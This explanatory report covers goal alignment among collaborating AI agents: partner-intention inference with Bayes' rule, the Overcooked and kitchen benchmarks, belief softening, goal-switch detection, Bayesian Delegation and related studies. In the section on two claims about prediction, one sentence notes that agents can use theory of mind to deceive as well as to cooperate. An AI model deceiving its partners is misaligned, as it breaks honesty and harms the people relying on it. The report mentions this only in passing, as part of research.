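# Predicting Partners' Intentions and Revising Plans: How Collaborating AI Agents Align Their Goals During Joint Work

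## What it means to align goals during joint work

Goal alignment during joint work is the process by which agents that share a task come to pursue the same or compatible goals after the work has begun. The agents may be computer programs, robots or people. In AI research, "alignment" more often means giving an AI system values that people hold. This report uses the term more narrowly, for partners who share a task but have not fully settled what each of them wants or will do.

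Most of the problem can be illustrated by two cooks who share a kitchen and cannot talk. They have two orders, one for onion soup and one for tomato soup. Each cook has a *goal*, which is the outcome they are working towards, such as the onion soup. A *plan* is the sequence of steps for reaching it, such as putting three onions in a pot, letting them cook, fetching a plate, taking out the soup and serving it. The cook's *intention* is the step they have currently settled on, such as fetching a plate, and their *actions* are the single movements that carry it out. A partner sees only the actions. When one cook walks towards the vegetables, the other cannot tell which soup this is for, even though their own best next step may depend on it.

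*Resonating Minds* (Pöppel, Kahl and Kopp, 2021) describes simulated cooks whose program has one layer for the order a cook is working on and another for its next step. The separation matters because partners can agree at one level and clash at the other. For example, two cooks who both want to make onion soup may both go for a plate while the pot is still empty, while cooks making different soups may work without conflict until they need the same pot.

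### Why partners cannot settle everything beforehand

The cooks could try to agree on everything before they start. In the strongest version, a central controller works out the best plan for the whole team and each agent carries out its share. In a looser version, each agent plans for itself under common rules. Players of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which people see everyone's cards except their own, often agree in advance on what a hint will mean. Strangers at a casual football match agree on who will keep goal. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) uses both as examples of partners who share conventions without having trained together.

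Such agreements can stop being enough for ordinary reasons. The partner may be a stranger. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of self-driving cars from different firms, which meet in new traffic situations every day. The surroundings may change, because someone blocks the way to the plates or leaves an onion on the wrong counter. The partners may also know different things. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) includes a test kitchen in which only one cook can see the recipe, so the other must work out the dish from the ingredients its partner carries and puts in the pot. A convention for signalling the recipe would help, but no earlier agreement could supply the recipe itself.

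The remaining way to align goals is to adjust during the work. Each agent watches its partner, forms a view of what the partner is doing and changes its own plan to suit. Prior agreement and adjustment usually go together. In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, the philosopher Michael Bratman (2022) points out that people have good reason to leave their plans partial, since they have limited capacity to work out details and will know more later. A traveller can decide to visit a sister in Boston next month without yet deciding how to get from the airport to her house. Pöppel and colleagues note that combining accurate prediction of other agents with optimal planning takes too much computation to run in real time in a complex setting, so working systems take shortcuts.

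### Matching and dividing

When an agent sees what its partner is doing, whether it should do the same or something different depends on the task. Suppose one cook sees another pick up an onion. If they need to work on the same soup, the first cook should work on onion soup too. If the pot needs only one more onion, the first cook should fetch a plate instead.

*Matching* is the problem of getting both partners to choose the same thing. Hu and colleagues reduce it to a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten identical levers and earn a point if they pull the same one. Because they cannot tell the levers apart, they succeed one time in ten. Now suppose one lever is worth only 0.9 points. If both players pick at random among the other nine, they can expect about 0.11 points. They do better to choose the inferior lever, the only one both can single out, because they then get 0.9 points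 every time.

Repeated play makes matching easier, because once two players have chosen the same lever, they can keep choosing it. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, ran ten rounds with five levers and numbered the levers differently for each player, so the players could not match by both choosing "lever one". Random choice would earn 2 points on average, while two copies of the language model GPT-5.2 earned about 7.2.

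*Dividing* is the problem of getting each partner to choose a different step. Pöppel and colleagues give the example "So you are getting the plate? Then I will get the cutlery." Similarity between partners makes this harder, because two agents that reason identically from identical positions will both go or both wait unless chance or some difference in role separates them. Hayler and colleagues saw this in a game about a brittle bridge. When they gave copies of the model Grok 4.1 Fast a set of general principles for coordinating safely, the agents' caution prevented the worst outcomes, and the average score rose from about −150 to −16. But the share of failed runs also rose, from 14 to 30 per cent of 50 runs, as the same caution left agents stuck on either side, each waiting for the other to cross.

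Real tasks mix the two problems. In the kitchen task in *NestRL* (2026), partners have to agree on one of several recipes and then coordinate the timing of their separate steps. An agent will fail to agree on a recipe if it always does the opposite of its partner, and will fail to coordinate the steps if it always copies its partner.

### Predicting a partner one has never met

Both problems get easier for an agent that can predict what its partner will do. *Theory of mind* is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to others and use them to predict behavior. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a response to the basic difficulty that an agent can only partly observe these states in others and must infer the rest.

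*Zero-shot coordination* is the demanding case in which separately built agents must work together when they first meet, without joint training. In the pure form Hu and colleagues defined, an agent also has no time to change its policy, its rule for choosing actions, after meeting its partner. In the related field of ad hoc teamwork, an agent can learn about its teammates as they work. Alignment during joint work involves ideas from both, because even a fixed policy can include instructions for reacting to what a partner does.

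Researchers usually train cooperating agents through *self-play*, pairing each agent with copies of itself. This tends to produce private codes. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) mentions Hanabi agents that came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, a convention no human partner would guess. Researchers therefore also test agents in *cross-play*, pairing them with agents from separate training runs. A large drop in performance from self-play to cross-play suggests that the agents depended on habits their new partners lack.

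Such a pairing failed in a small game that Hayler and colleagues gave to language models. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob must name the animal. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal with a light for free, or spend 5 points to remove the wall between them. With an agreed code, they could use the light and earn the full 10. Strangers have no code, so their best option is to remove the wall, which guarantees them a net 5 points. In one episode Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, took "light on" to mean cat, while GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took it to mean dog. In its written reasoning, each model presented its own reading as the usual or natural one. Neither doubted that its partner would read the light the same way, although Hayler and colleagues caution that the models may simply have failed to notice that they had no shared convention. Newer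 models are not reliably better at this game. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

### The Overcooked test

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from Overcooked, a simulated kitchen that Carroll and colleagues adapted from a video game. Two cooks move about a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, transfer it to a dish and deliver it, which earns the team 20 points. At each step a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of it.

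Carroll and colleagues describe a situation in which a wrong prediction spoils the work. A person stands near the plates and a finished soup, while an AI cook faces a pot that still needs an onion. It would be most efficient for the person to add the onion while the AI serves the soup, but the person is evidently going for a plate. An AI cook that expects its partner to behave optimally will also go for a plate, so neither adds the onion.

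The original test measured coordination less well than it first seemed to. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) suspected that agents failed with new partners mainly because those partners led them into unfamiliar situations, such as a plate on an unusual counter. They started agents' practice from a wider range of situations but still trained each agent only with itself. The table gives average scores before and after this change.

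| Kitchen | What makes it hard | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play after wider practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Cooks collide | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each side suits different jobs | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | Cooks must share a narrow loop | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can serve a dish alone | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over the counter beats carrying them round | 163 | 59 | 140 |

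In two of the original Overcooked kitchens, agents scored almost as well with strangers as with their own partners, and wider practice recovered most of the loss in the others. A good score in that game is therefore weak evidence that an agent understands its partner. Gessler and colleagues' new version restricts what each cook can see, hides the recipe from some of them and adds chance. Some of its kitchens also require partners to work out a signalling code while they play. In these kitchens, wider practice no longer makes up most of the loss. In one of them, agents scored 161 with their own partner and −55 with a stranger.

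As of late 2026, AI agents can do well even in these kitchens. Chirra and colleagues gave recent language models a set of programming tools and two hours to write and test a program for the cooks, which then played without further help from the model. In the kitchen just mentioned, programs by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 174 with their own partner and 172 with a partner from a separate run. Coding agents had the best cross-play scores in all six kitchens tested. Chirra and colleagues found that some programs modelled their partner's responses, detected when the partner departed from a convention, and then set up a new one. It is unclear from the scores alone how much of the success is due to this partner modelling, or how the programs would do with people, since their partners in the kitchens were other programs.

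### Active inference in plain words

Several models of joint work rest on *active inference*, a framework in which an agent keeps predicting what it will observe and tries to keep the mismatch between prediction and observation small. It can reduce the mismatch through perception, by revising its beliefs, or through action, by making its prediction come true. For example, a cook who expects three onions in the pot but sees two can conclude that the onion soup is less far along than it thought, or it can add an onion. How much the cook revises its belief depends on how certain it was and how clear the evidence is.

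In this view, an agent's goals are predictions about itself. A cook that strongly predicts it will serve onion soup acts to make that happen. Pöppel and colleagues also use a partner's behaviour as evidence that shifts a cook's beliefs about its own goals and intentions, which they call belief resonance. Their cooks need no explicit plan for the team, but the model does not search for the best division of labour.

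### What acting together requires

Philosophers have long asked what makes an activity joint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* recounts an example from John Searle in which people scattered around a park run to a shelter when it starts to rain. On another day, the same people make the same movements as dancers in a performance. Only the dancers are acting together, and Searle attributed the difference to their intentions. Anyone inferring a shared goal from movement alone faces this ambiguity.

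Bratman builds shared intention out of ordinary individual intentions. For two people to share an intention to travel to Boston, it is enough that:

- each intends that they travel there together;
- each intends that this come about partly through the other's intention, which rules out putting the other in the boot of the car;
- each intends that their detailed plans fit together and that they respond to one another along the way;
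- each intention lasts, other things being equal, only as long as the other's does;
- all of this is largely out in the open between them.

Much of the account depends on the third condition, that the partners' plans fit together. Two people do not yet share an intention to paint a house if one intends to paint it all green and the other all purple. They may, however, have different reasons for painting it. In Bratman's view, responding to each other is not enough, since strangers on a crowded pavement adjust to each other skilfully without walking together. Searle objected that cooperative intentions are basic and that no combination of individual intentions yields them. In reply, Bratman claims only that his conditions are sufficient, and allows that other psychological mechanisms could play the same role.

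Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus turned similar ideas into a specification for computer agents, the SharedPlans model, in *Collaborative plans for complex group action* (1996). In their example, Kate and Dan cook dinner. She makes the starter, he makes lasagne and they make dessert together. They must mutually believe in a recipe, though it may be incomplete. Each must intend that the dinner get made and that the other succeed, and they need individual or joint plans for the parts. Kate intends *to* make the starter, which commits her to working out how and doing it. She intends *that* Dan be able to make the lasagne, which commits her to leaving him the pan he needs and to considering whether to help if he runs into trouble.

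This describes the state partners should reach well, and it allows plans to become less complete again when something fails. But it relies on communication to establish mutual belief, and Grosz and Kraus left continual monitoring of a partner's actions out of scope. Two cooks who cannot talk have to get close to the same state by watching each other.

### Two claims about prediction

Partner prediction is of interest because of two claims. The first is that it makes a team more *cooperative*, meaning that partners complete more joint work, obstruct each other less and help where help is useful. The second is that it makes a team more *predictable*, meaning that a partner or an outside observer can better forecast what its members will do next.

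The first claim is plausible but depends on how accurate the prediction is and how the agent uses it. Carroll and colleagues found that agents trained with a rough model of human play worked better with a simulated person than agents trained only with each other. But a planning program that relied on a rough model could do much worse than one with an exact model, because the cooks got stuck. Mirsky and colleagues add that agents can use theory of mind to deceive as well as to cooperate. They want tests of whether partner models help agents anticipate their partners and recover from misunderstandings, over time and across different partners. Isolated theory-of-mind questions cannot show this.

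A cook that makes onion soup whatever happens is perfectly predictable, even though it makes no predictions about its partner. If it instead revises its plan with every new guess about its partner, it may be more useful but harder to predict, especially if the partner is revising its own plan in response.

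## Inferring a partner's goal from its actions

*Inverse planning* starts from the actions someone has taken and looks for the goal that would make them sensible, whereas ordinary planning looks for actions that would achieve a given goal. For example, a cook that sees its partner walk to the onions can consider which soup would give the partner a reason to go there. Researchers in automated planning study the same problem under the name *goal recognition*.

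### Bayes' rule, step by step

The usual calculation has five steps:

1. List the goals the partner might have, such as onion soup and tomato soup.
2. Give each goal a *prior*, its probability before the partner does anything. If both soups are on order, 0.5 each is reasonable.
3. For each goal, estimate the *likelihood* of the action the partner has just taken, meaning how probable that action would be if the partner had that goal.
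4. Multiply each prior by its likelihood, then divide by the total so that the results add up to 1. These updated beliefs are the *posteriors*.
5. Use the posteriors as the priors for the next action.

In symbols, for a goal g and an action a, with the sum running over every goal g′ on the list:

P(g | a) = P(a | g) P(g) / Σ P(a | g′) P(g′)

Suppose a cook making onion soup would step towards the onions with probability 0.9, and a cook making tomato soup would do so with probability 0.02. An agent that considers the two soups equally likely sees its partner take that step. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.45 and 0.01, so the agent's belief in onion soup rises from 0.5 to 0.45/0.46, or about 0.98. Only the ratio of the likelihoods, here 45 to 1, affects the update. An action that is equally likely under both goals does not change the belief, however unusual the action is.

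### Where the likelihoods come from

The third step is the difficult one, because the observer needs a theory of how someone with a given goal behaves. A common theory is that people and programs tend to do what pays off. For each goal, the observer works out the future reward it would expect from each available action, written Q, and passes these values through a *softmax*, which turns them into probabilities:

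P(a | g) ∝ exp(β Q(a, g))

The number β measures how reliably the partner picks the better action. At β = 0 the partner acts at random, and at high values it almost always picks the best action. If one action is worth two points more than another, the partner is about 7.4 times as likely to pick it when β = 1, and about 2.7 times as likely when β = 0.5.

Computing expected rewards takes a lot of work because the observer has to solve a planning problem for every goal it considers. People seem to avoid some of this work. Schröder, Heinrich and Kopp (2025), in *Towards fluid human-agent collaboration*, cite evidence that people under time pressure are more likely to assume that others are acting out of habit.

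**Comparing plan costs.** In 2010, Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, showed how to get likelihoods from ordinary planning software. They run the planner twice for each goal. One run finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions, and the other finds the cheapest plan that does not. If Δ is the first cost minus the second, the likelihood of the observations O is:

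P(O | g) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ))

They use the second run because a single move can be efficient for several goals. For example, an agent on a grid might first move up when its three possible goals all lie above it: one to the left, one straight ahead and one to the right. Moving up is part of a shortest path to all three, so checking for wasted effort cannot separate them. But an agent bound for the middle goal would need two extra moves to avoid going up first, while an agent bound for either side goal could start sideways without lengthening its path. With β = 1 and equal priors, the middle goal gets a probability of 0.47 and the others get 0.27 each.

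The method also works when an agent takes detours. In the main example, an agent moves through an 11-by-11 grid on a path that is not the shortest route to any of six goals. An earlier version of the method accepted a goal only if the path was the most efficient way to reach it, so it would have rejected all six. The newer version ranks them. Three wrong goals rank highest until step 3, and only the true goal remains likely after step 11.

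Ramírez and Geffner's formula compares only the best plan that includes the observed action with the best plan that does not. If an agent has four equally good plans and only one includes the observed action, the formula gives that action a likelihood of one half, when one quarter would be more accurate. Speed is a larger problem. In a kitchen task with three candidate goals, an exact planner took between 78 and 488 seconds per problem on the computers of the time. A fast approximate planner took less than two seconds and did about as well. But in a block-stacking puzzle with 20 candidate goals and a tenth of the actions visible, the approximate planner never ranked the true goal among the most likely. The exact planner always did, although it left an average of six goals tied for first place.

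For each goal and next step a partner might have, the AI cooks built by Pöppel and colleagues work out which action they would take in the partner's position and give that action a likelihood of 0.9. Spreading the remaining 0.1 evenly over the game's other five actions gives each 0.02. A cook therefore needs only one prediction per possibility, which its own program for choosing actions can supply, and does not have to put a value on every action.

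**Learning from examples.** A developer can also collect action sequences, label each with the goal or intention behind it, and train a neural network or another classifier to predict the label. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *I've Changed My Mind*, did this for a robot that cooks with a person. They generated 10,000 action sequences for each of 30 recipes and trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. It predicted the right recipe for 86.8 per cent of sequences not used in training. A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, did about as well but took longer to run. Such classifiers output the posterior directly. Because every recipe had the same number of examples, the output in this study is also roughly proportional to the likelihood, so a robot could combine it with a different prior. The classifier is less reliable when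 a person cooks in a way the examples do not cover.

A general-purpose language model can score an agent's candidate goals without special training. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) gave models a formal description of a task, a list of goals and some of the actions an agent had taken. They compared the results with those of a *landmark* method, which finds the actions that every plan for a goal must include and counts how many have already occurred. The table shows how often the true goal was among those ranked first, averaged over problems from four types of task.

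| Share of actions seen | Landmark method | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 67% | 47% | 44% |
| 30% | 59% | 69% | 37% | 32% |
| 50% | 69% | 77% | 45% | 36% |
| 70% | 87% | 86% | 55% | 38% |
| 100% | 99% | 97% | 79% | 45% |

GPT-OSS leads early partly because it hedges. With a tenth of the actions visible, it ranked an average of 4.9 of about 14 goals joint first, compared with 1.3 for the landmark method. GPT-4o's result is more serious for joint work, because it did no better after seeing the whole plan than after seeing a tenth of it. Gusmão and colleagues attribute this to the model holding on to its background expectations about which goals are likely. An observer like that will not notice when its partner does something unexpected. The researchers also asked for the scores before the explanation, so the models could not use the written explanation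 to work out the scores.

### Why a confident belief is slow to change

Bayes' rule as set out above treats the partner's goal as fixed. This is a problem when the partner changes goals, because old evidence counts as much as new evidence.

In the two-soup example, an action has a likelihood of 0.9 under the soup it fits and 0.02 under the other. Each action that fits onion soup therefore multiplies the odds in its favour by 45, so three of them raise even odds to about 91,000 to 1. If the partner then switches to tomato soup, each new action divides the odds by 45. It takes three such actions to return to even odds and a fourth to make tomato soup the clear favourite. By then, the other cook may have put an onion in the wrong pot. After ten onion actions, it would take eleven tomato actions to make tomato soup the favourite.

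Pöppel and colleagues avoid this by softening the belief after each update. They replace each probability P with exp(2P), then scale the results to add up to 1. If Bayes' rule makes the cook certain of one of two goals, softening lowers that goal's probability from 1 to e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88. The table shows the belief in onion soup with and without this step.

| Partner's actions so far | Bayes' rule alone | With softening |
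|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 onion | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| 3 onion | 0.99999 | 0.88 |
| 3 onion, 1 tomato | 0.9995 | 0.19 |
| 3 onion, 2 tomato | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| 3 onion, 3 tomato | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 3 onion, 4 tomato | 0.02 | 0.12 |

With softening, a single action involving a tomato is enough to make tomato soup the likely goal. Bayes' rule raises the probability of tomato soup from 0.12 to about 0.86, and softening then lowers it to 0.81.

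A single misleading action has the same effect. Suppose the partner is still making onion soup but steps towards the tomatoes to let the other cook pass. The belief in onion soup hardly moves under Bayes' rule alone, but the softened belief falls to 0.19, and the other cook may start helping with the wrong dish. The next onion action brings the belief back to 0.84, so the error is brief, but a partner who often steps aside will cause many such errors.

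Softening also makes the cook gradually forget what it learned from earlier actions. When the partner does something that fits both soups equally well, such as fetching a plate, Bayes' rule alone would leave the belief unchanged. Softening pulls it towards 0.5, from 0.88 to about 0.72 after five such actions. The cap also falls as the number of possibilities grows. With a dozen possibilities, roughly the number of next steps that Pöppel and colleagues' cooks consider, the same formula cannot give any one of them a probability above about 0.40.

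The formula also adds a constant of 0.1 to each probability before taking the exponential, which was meant to keep any goal from being ruled out. As published, the constant has no effect, because it multiplies every exponential by the same factor, e^0.2, which cancels when the results are scaled to add up to 1. Noise that differed between goals would not cancel, and the list of settings calls the term "random noise", but the text describes it as fixed. The cooks' quick reactions therefore come from the softening alone.

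A more direct solution is to model the chance that the partner switches goals. Before each update, the observer moves a little probability from every goal to the others. If it assumes a 5 per cent chance of a switch at each step, one tomato action after a long run of onion actions raises the probability of tomato soup to about 0.71. At 1 per cent, the first tomato action raises it to only 0.32, and a second raises it to 0.96. The assumed switch rate therefore determines how fast the observer reacts, and researchers can check that rate against the partner's real behaviour. As with softening, faster reactions bring more false alarms.

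### Detecting a switch among known goals

Both of these methods weaken all old evidence. But a partner that changes dishes may still need some of its earlier work, such as chopped vegetables, which are useful in both a stew and a salad. The robot in *I've Changed My Mind* therefore tries to work out when the switch happened and which earlier actions are still relevant.

Ghose and colleagues give the robot 30 recipes and many of the possible orders of steps for each. The robot and the person take turns. The robot keeps up to three sets of past actions that might belong to the current dish, and adds each new action to all of them. If none of the sets fits any recipe, it infers that the person has changed dishes. It then drops the person's past actions, starting with those that the fewest recipes share, until the rest could all belong to one dish. It adds the latest action to the remaining ones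 and starts again from that set.

The robot also tries to make the person's goal easier to infer by choosing steps that many of the remaining recipes need. Since neither of them can repeat a step, the person is left with the more distinctive ones, which reveal the dish.

Ghose and colleagues tested this in simulation on all 870 ordered pairs of a first and second recipe. A session without mistakes took 28.7 steps on average. One simulated person never changed goal, another changed once at a random point, and a third changed once and also made a mistake with probability 0.1 at each step. The new method was compared mainly with an existing one called Recursive Bayesian, which allows for goal switches in the way just described but infers the goal mainly from the latest action. When the person kept to one dish, both methods identified it about halfway through. When the person switched, the new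 method identified the new dish sooner, was correct more often and wasted fewer steps. Ghose and colleagues give these results only as graphs, so the exact size of the advantage is hard to state.

The result with mistakes is more impressive because a mistake can look just like a change of mind. A person who takes about 14 of the 28.7 steps and errs 10% of the time will make at least one mistake in roughly three out of four sessions.

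They also tested a physical robot once, with one of the researchers as the cook. The researcher started a berry smoothie and then switched to a fruit parfait. Both dishes use yogurt, so fetching it didn't show which one the researcher was making. The robot detected the change when the researcher put the yogurt in a glass instead of the blender. Given the same actions, Recursive Bayesian had difficulty inferring the goal until the final step.

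This shows that no inference method can detect a switch between two dishes until the partner does something that only one of them requires. The set-up also made the robot's task easier because the person named each action aloud, could not pause, and always wanted one of the 30 listed dishes.

### Goals outside any fixed list

Bayes' rule divides belief among the listed goals, so it can produce a confident answer even when the true goal is missing. Suppose the partner is making mushroom soup, which is not listed, and each of its actions has a likelihood of 0.04 under onion soup and 0.02 under tomato soup. After five actions, the odds are 32 to 1 for onion soup, even though a cook making onion soup would almost never behave this way.

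One safeguard is to add a "something else" entry that gives each of the game's six actions a likelihood of one in six. Even with a prior of only 1 per cent, this entry is about 25 times as probable as onion soup after those five actions. This shows that the observer's list is incomplete, though not what the partner is making. The switch detector in *I've Changed My Mind* has no such entry, so it would probably mistake work on an unlisted dish for repeated changes of goal.

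A different Yale system, BALI, works without a preset list of goals. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026), the person first states a loose preference, such as wanting a quick Italian dinner. At each turn, a language model proposes dishes that fit the person's words and actions so far. It scores them, adds new ones and drops those that no longer fit. For example, the request leaves both pasta and rice possible, but once the person adds pasta to the pot, only the sauce remains uncertain.

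The robot can then ask about the sauce. It measures its uncertainty as entropy, H = −Σ p log p, which is zero when it is sure of one dish and reaches its maximum, log n, when n dishes are equally likely. It asks a question when H is greater than C log n, where C is the penalty for interrupting. If C is 0.5, the robot asks once its uncertainty passes half the maximum. The penalty is highest just after a question and then falls, which prevents a string of interruptions. The robot picks the question whose answer it expects to reduce the entropy most. If it is unsure whether the dish is oatmeal or a parfait, asking "warm or chilled?" will tell it which, while a question about fruit might not.

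The table gives results from 967 simulated sessions in which the robot did not know which dishes were possible. The recipes averaged 22.7 steps. An error is an extra step that the robot caused.

| How the robot chose its steps | Errors per session | Top guess correct |
|---|---|---|
| A language model picked each step directly | 11.4 to 13.1 | 45 to 56% |
| From dialogue only | 13.4 | 57% |
| From actions only | 11.8 | 50% |
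| BALI, without questions | 4.9 | 58% |
| BALI, with questions and a larger model | 3.1 | 79% |

Without questions, BALI made less than half as many errors as the other methods, although its top guess was hardly more accurate. One likely reason is that a robot can often help without knowing the exact dish. The true dish was among BALI's top three guesses 98 per cent of the time, so a step that suits all three is safe. Some of the gain may also come from planning several steps ahead, which the first two methods in the table do not do.

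Asking an average of about two questions per session raised the accuracy of the top guess by about 20 percentage points. Ghose and colleagues also report that, with questions, the last wrong guess came only 6 to 7 per cent of the way through a session. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that the top guess was wrong about a fifth of the time, so the error counts are safer evidence.

A complete list still helps when one exists. Without asking questions, the robot made 1.9 errors when it knew the 30 possible dishes, down from 4.9. When it also knew many ways of making each dish, errors fell to 0.12, and asking questions eliminated them. BALI's tests assumed that the person never changed goal, so they don't show how well it would handle a switch to an unlisted dish. BALI was also slow, taking 12 to 14 seconds to compute each turn in three trials with a physical robot.

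### Partners who act differently

The shortcut of asking "what would I do?" relies on the two cooks behaving similarly. Some differences are harmless, because an action the observer would not take for either soup has a likelihood of 0.02 under both, and Bayes' rule leaves the odds unchanged. A difference misleads the observer when it looks like pursuit of another goal. Suppose two routes lead to the onions. The observer would go right, but the partner always goes left, which is the way the observer would go for tomatoes. Every step the partner takes then counts as evidence for tomato soup, so the observer becomes more certain of the wrong answer the longer it watches.

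Actions that serve no goal can also mislead a program that treats every action as purposeful. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (2026) tests an older recogniser on a kitchen scene in which someone makes spaghetti carbonara. The recogniser identified the dish correctly at first, but after the researchers added one unrelated action to the record, it concluded that the cook was making carbonara and vanilla pudding. A probabilistic observer can treat such an action as noise if it gives unexplained actions a likelihood above zero.

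Even a perfectly efficient partner's actions can be misleading if the route to one goal passes another. *Proactive Assistance Agent with Online Goal Recognition* (Shen, Hu and Zhang, 2026) studies a helper that opens locked doors for an agent heading to an unknown room. The helper compares the cost of the agent's path so far with the lowest possible cost for each next step, such as reaching a key, and uses a softmax to turn the differences into likelihoods. In one layout, the agent must walk past the green goal to reach the red one. A helper that commits to a goal as soon as it looks slightly more likely than the others settles on green and never reconsiders.

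The agent needed about 40 steps on average without help. A helper that kept updating its beliefs about all the goals saved 13.7 steps. One that committed early saved 12.0, and one that made no inference and treated all goals as equally likely still saved 10.1. With only two possible goals, committing early worked as well as continuing to update, but it did worse as the number of goals grew.

Shen and colleagues then made the agent less rational than the helper expected by having it act at random some of the time. When 30 per cent of its actions were random, the agent took 58 steps with the helper that kept updating, 60 with the helper that made no inference, and 69 with the helper that committed early. Early commitment was worse than no inference at four of the five noise levels they tested, but at 40 per cent it gave the best result of the three. In these noisy conditions, continued updating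 saved only a few steps compared with making no inference, so most of its benefit was in avoiding confident mistakes.

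## Revising one's own plan in light of the prediction

An agent with a good guess about its partner's goal still has to decide what to do itself. It usually predicts what the partner will do and then chooses a *best response*, the action or policy that works best if the prediction is right. Researchers have implemented this step in different ways, and some of their agents do most of the computing before the work starts.

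### Deciding who does which job

In *Too Many Cooks*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2021) developed Bayesian Delegation, a method for cooks who cannot communicate and have never trained together. Each recipe consists of sub-tasks, such as chopping a tomato or putting it on a plate. Each cook keeps a probability for every *allocation*, a complete assignment of cooks to sub-tasks. With two cooks and two sub-tasks there are four allocations, because the cooks can split the sub-tasks in two ways or share either one. With n cooks and k available sub-tasks, there are kⁿ allocations.

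The procedure has four steps:

1. Whenever the set of available sub-tasks changes, rule out allocations whose sub-tasks cannot start yet, and give a higher prior to those that the cooks can finish soon.
2. After each time step, update the probabilities with Bayes' rule, using the softmax likelihood described earlier with β = 1.3.
3. Pick the most probable allocation and take on the sub-task it gives you.
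4. If your partner has the same sub-task, imagine a central planner who directs you both, find the best joint plan and carry out your own part. If your partner has a different sub-task, predict its movements and plan a best response that keeps out of its way.

Suppose a tomato and a lettuce lie in opposite directions and take equally long to chop, so each of the four allocations starts with a probability of 0.25. The game deducts 1 point per time step and another 0.1 per move, so a step in the wrong direction, which has to be retraced, loses 2.2 points. A step towards the tomato is therefore about 17 times as likely from a cook who wants the tomato as from one who wants the lettuce (e^(1.3 × 2.2) ≈ 17.5). After one cook steps towards the tomato and the other towards the lettuce, the matching allocation has a probability of about 0.90.

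A cook running this procedure judges its own actions as an outside observer would, ignoring what it privately intended. Both cooks therefore reason from the same evidence and tend to reach similar beliefs about who is doing what. Their beliefs can still differ slightly because each cook's planner is partly random.

Wu and colleagues tested the method in three kitchens with three recipes, and ran each combination 20 times, with a limit of 100 time steps per run. They compared it with four simpler types of cook. In the table, an "undone action" reverses the previous action, such as stepping left and then right.

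| Type of cook | What it lacks | Steps (two cooks) | Sub-tasks completed (two cooks) | Undone actions (two cooks) | Steps (three cooks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | – | 35.3 | 98% | 1.0 | 34.5 |
| Fixed Beliefs | Never updates its beliefs | 37.6 | 95% | 2.6 | 41.3 |
| Uniform Priors | Starts with all allocations equally likely | 50.4 | 94% | 5.3 | 56.8 |
| Divide and Conquer | Cannot share a sub-task | 71.6 | 61% | 13.1 | 67.2 |
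| Greedy | Ignores what others are doing | 71.1 | 57% | 17.2 | 75.9 |

With two cooks, learning from the partner's actions accounts for little of the gain. Fixed Beliefs doesn't learn from them, yet it took only about two steps longer, a difference within the statistical error. Uniform Priors does learn from them, but it took 15 steps longer because it starts without a sensible guess about how the work will be divided. Learning matters more with three cooks, where Fixed Beliefs took about seven steps longer. It also matters when a recipe can be completed in several orders. In one kitchen, a counter confines each cook to one half, and the pair can assemble a salad in three orders. Neither can finish alone, so they have to converge on one order, and cooks who don't learn do this only by luck. Often one ends up holding a plate and the other lettuce, and neither puts its item down for the other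 to take.

The advantage also shrinks with unfamiliar partners. In the preprint of the study, by Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), Bayesian Delegation averaged 48.3 steps when paired with the four other types, compared with 48.8 for Uniform Priors and 50.0 for Fixed Beliefs. Bayesian Delegation did help weak partners somewhat. A Greedy cook needed 71 steps with another Greedy cook and 59 with a Bayesian Delegation cook.

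The main drawback is the amount of computing required, since a cook has to solve a planning problem for every allocation. A single simulation took roughly three hours on one processor core and up to 15 gigabytes of memory, whereas Pöppel and colleagues report comparable team performance from a method that needs much less computing. A typical failure occurs in shared sub-tasks, because a cook cannot tell when its own part is over. After passing the lettuce across the counter for its partner to chop, it should move on to the tomato, but it still treats the lettuce as a joint job until the chopping is done.

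### Simulating the partner's next moves

Bayesian Delegation assumes that everyone is working on the same recipe. Dann, Yao and colleagues (2023) drop this assumption in *Multi-Agent Intention Recognition and Progression*. Their agent has several goals and must decide which to advance next, while another agent with unknown goals uses the same materials.

The agent chooses its next step by *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible next steps and estimates the value of each by simulating many futures. To run these simulations, the agent needs goals for its partner, which it infers as it goes along. For each candidate goal g, it measures how surprising the partner's actions would be as −log π(a | s, g), where π is the probability that someone pursuing g takes action a in situation s. It then averages this surprise over time, weighting each action 5 per cent less than the one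 after it. An action therefore loses half its weight in about 14 steps, and old evidence cannot pile up as it does under the plain form of Bayes' rule. The agent keeps every goal whose average surprise is close to the lowest, since its partner may have more than one goal.

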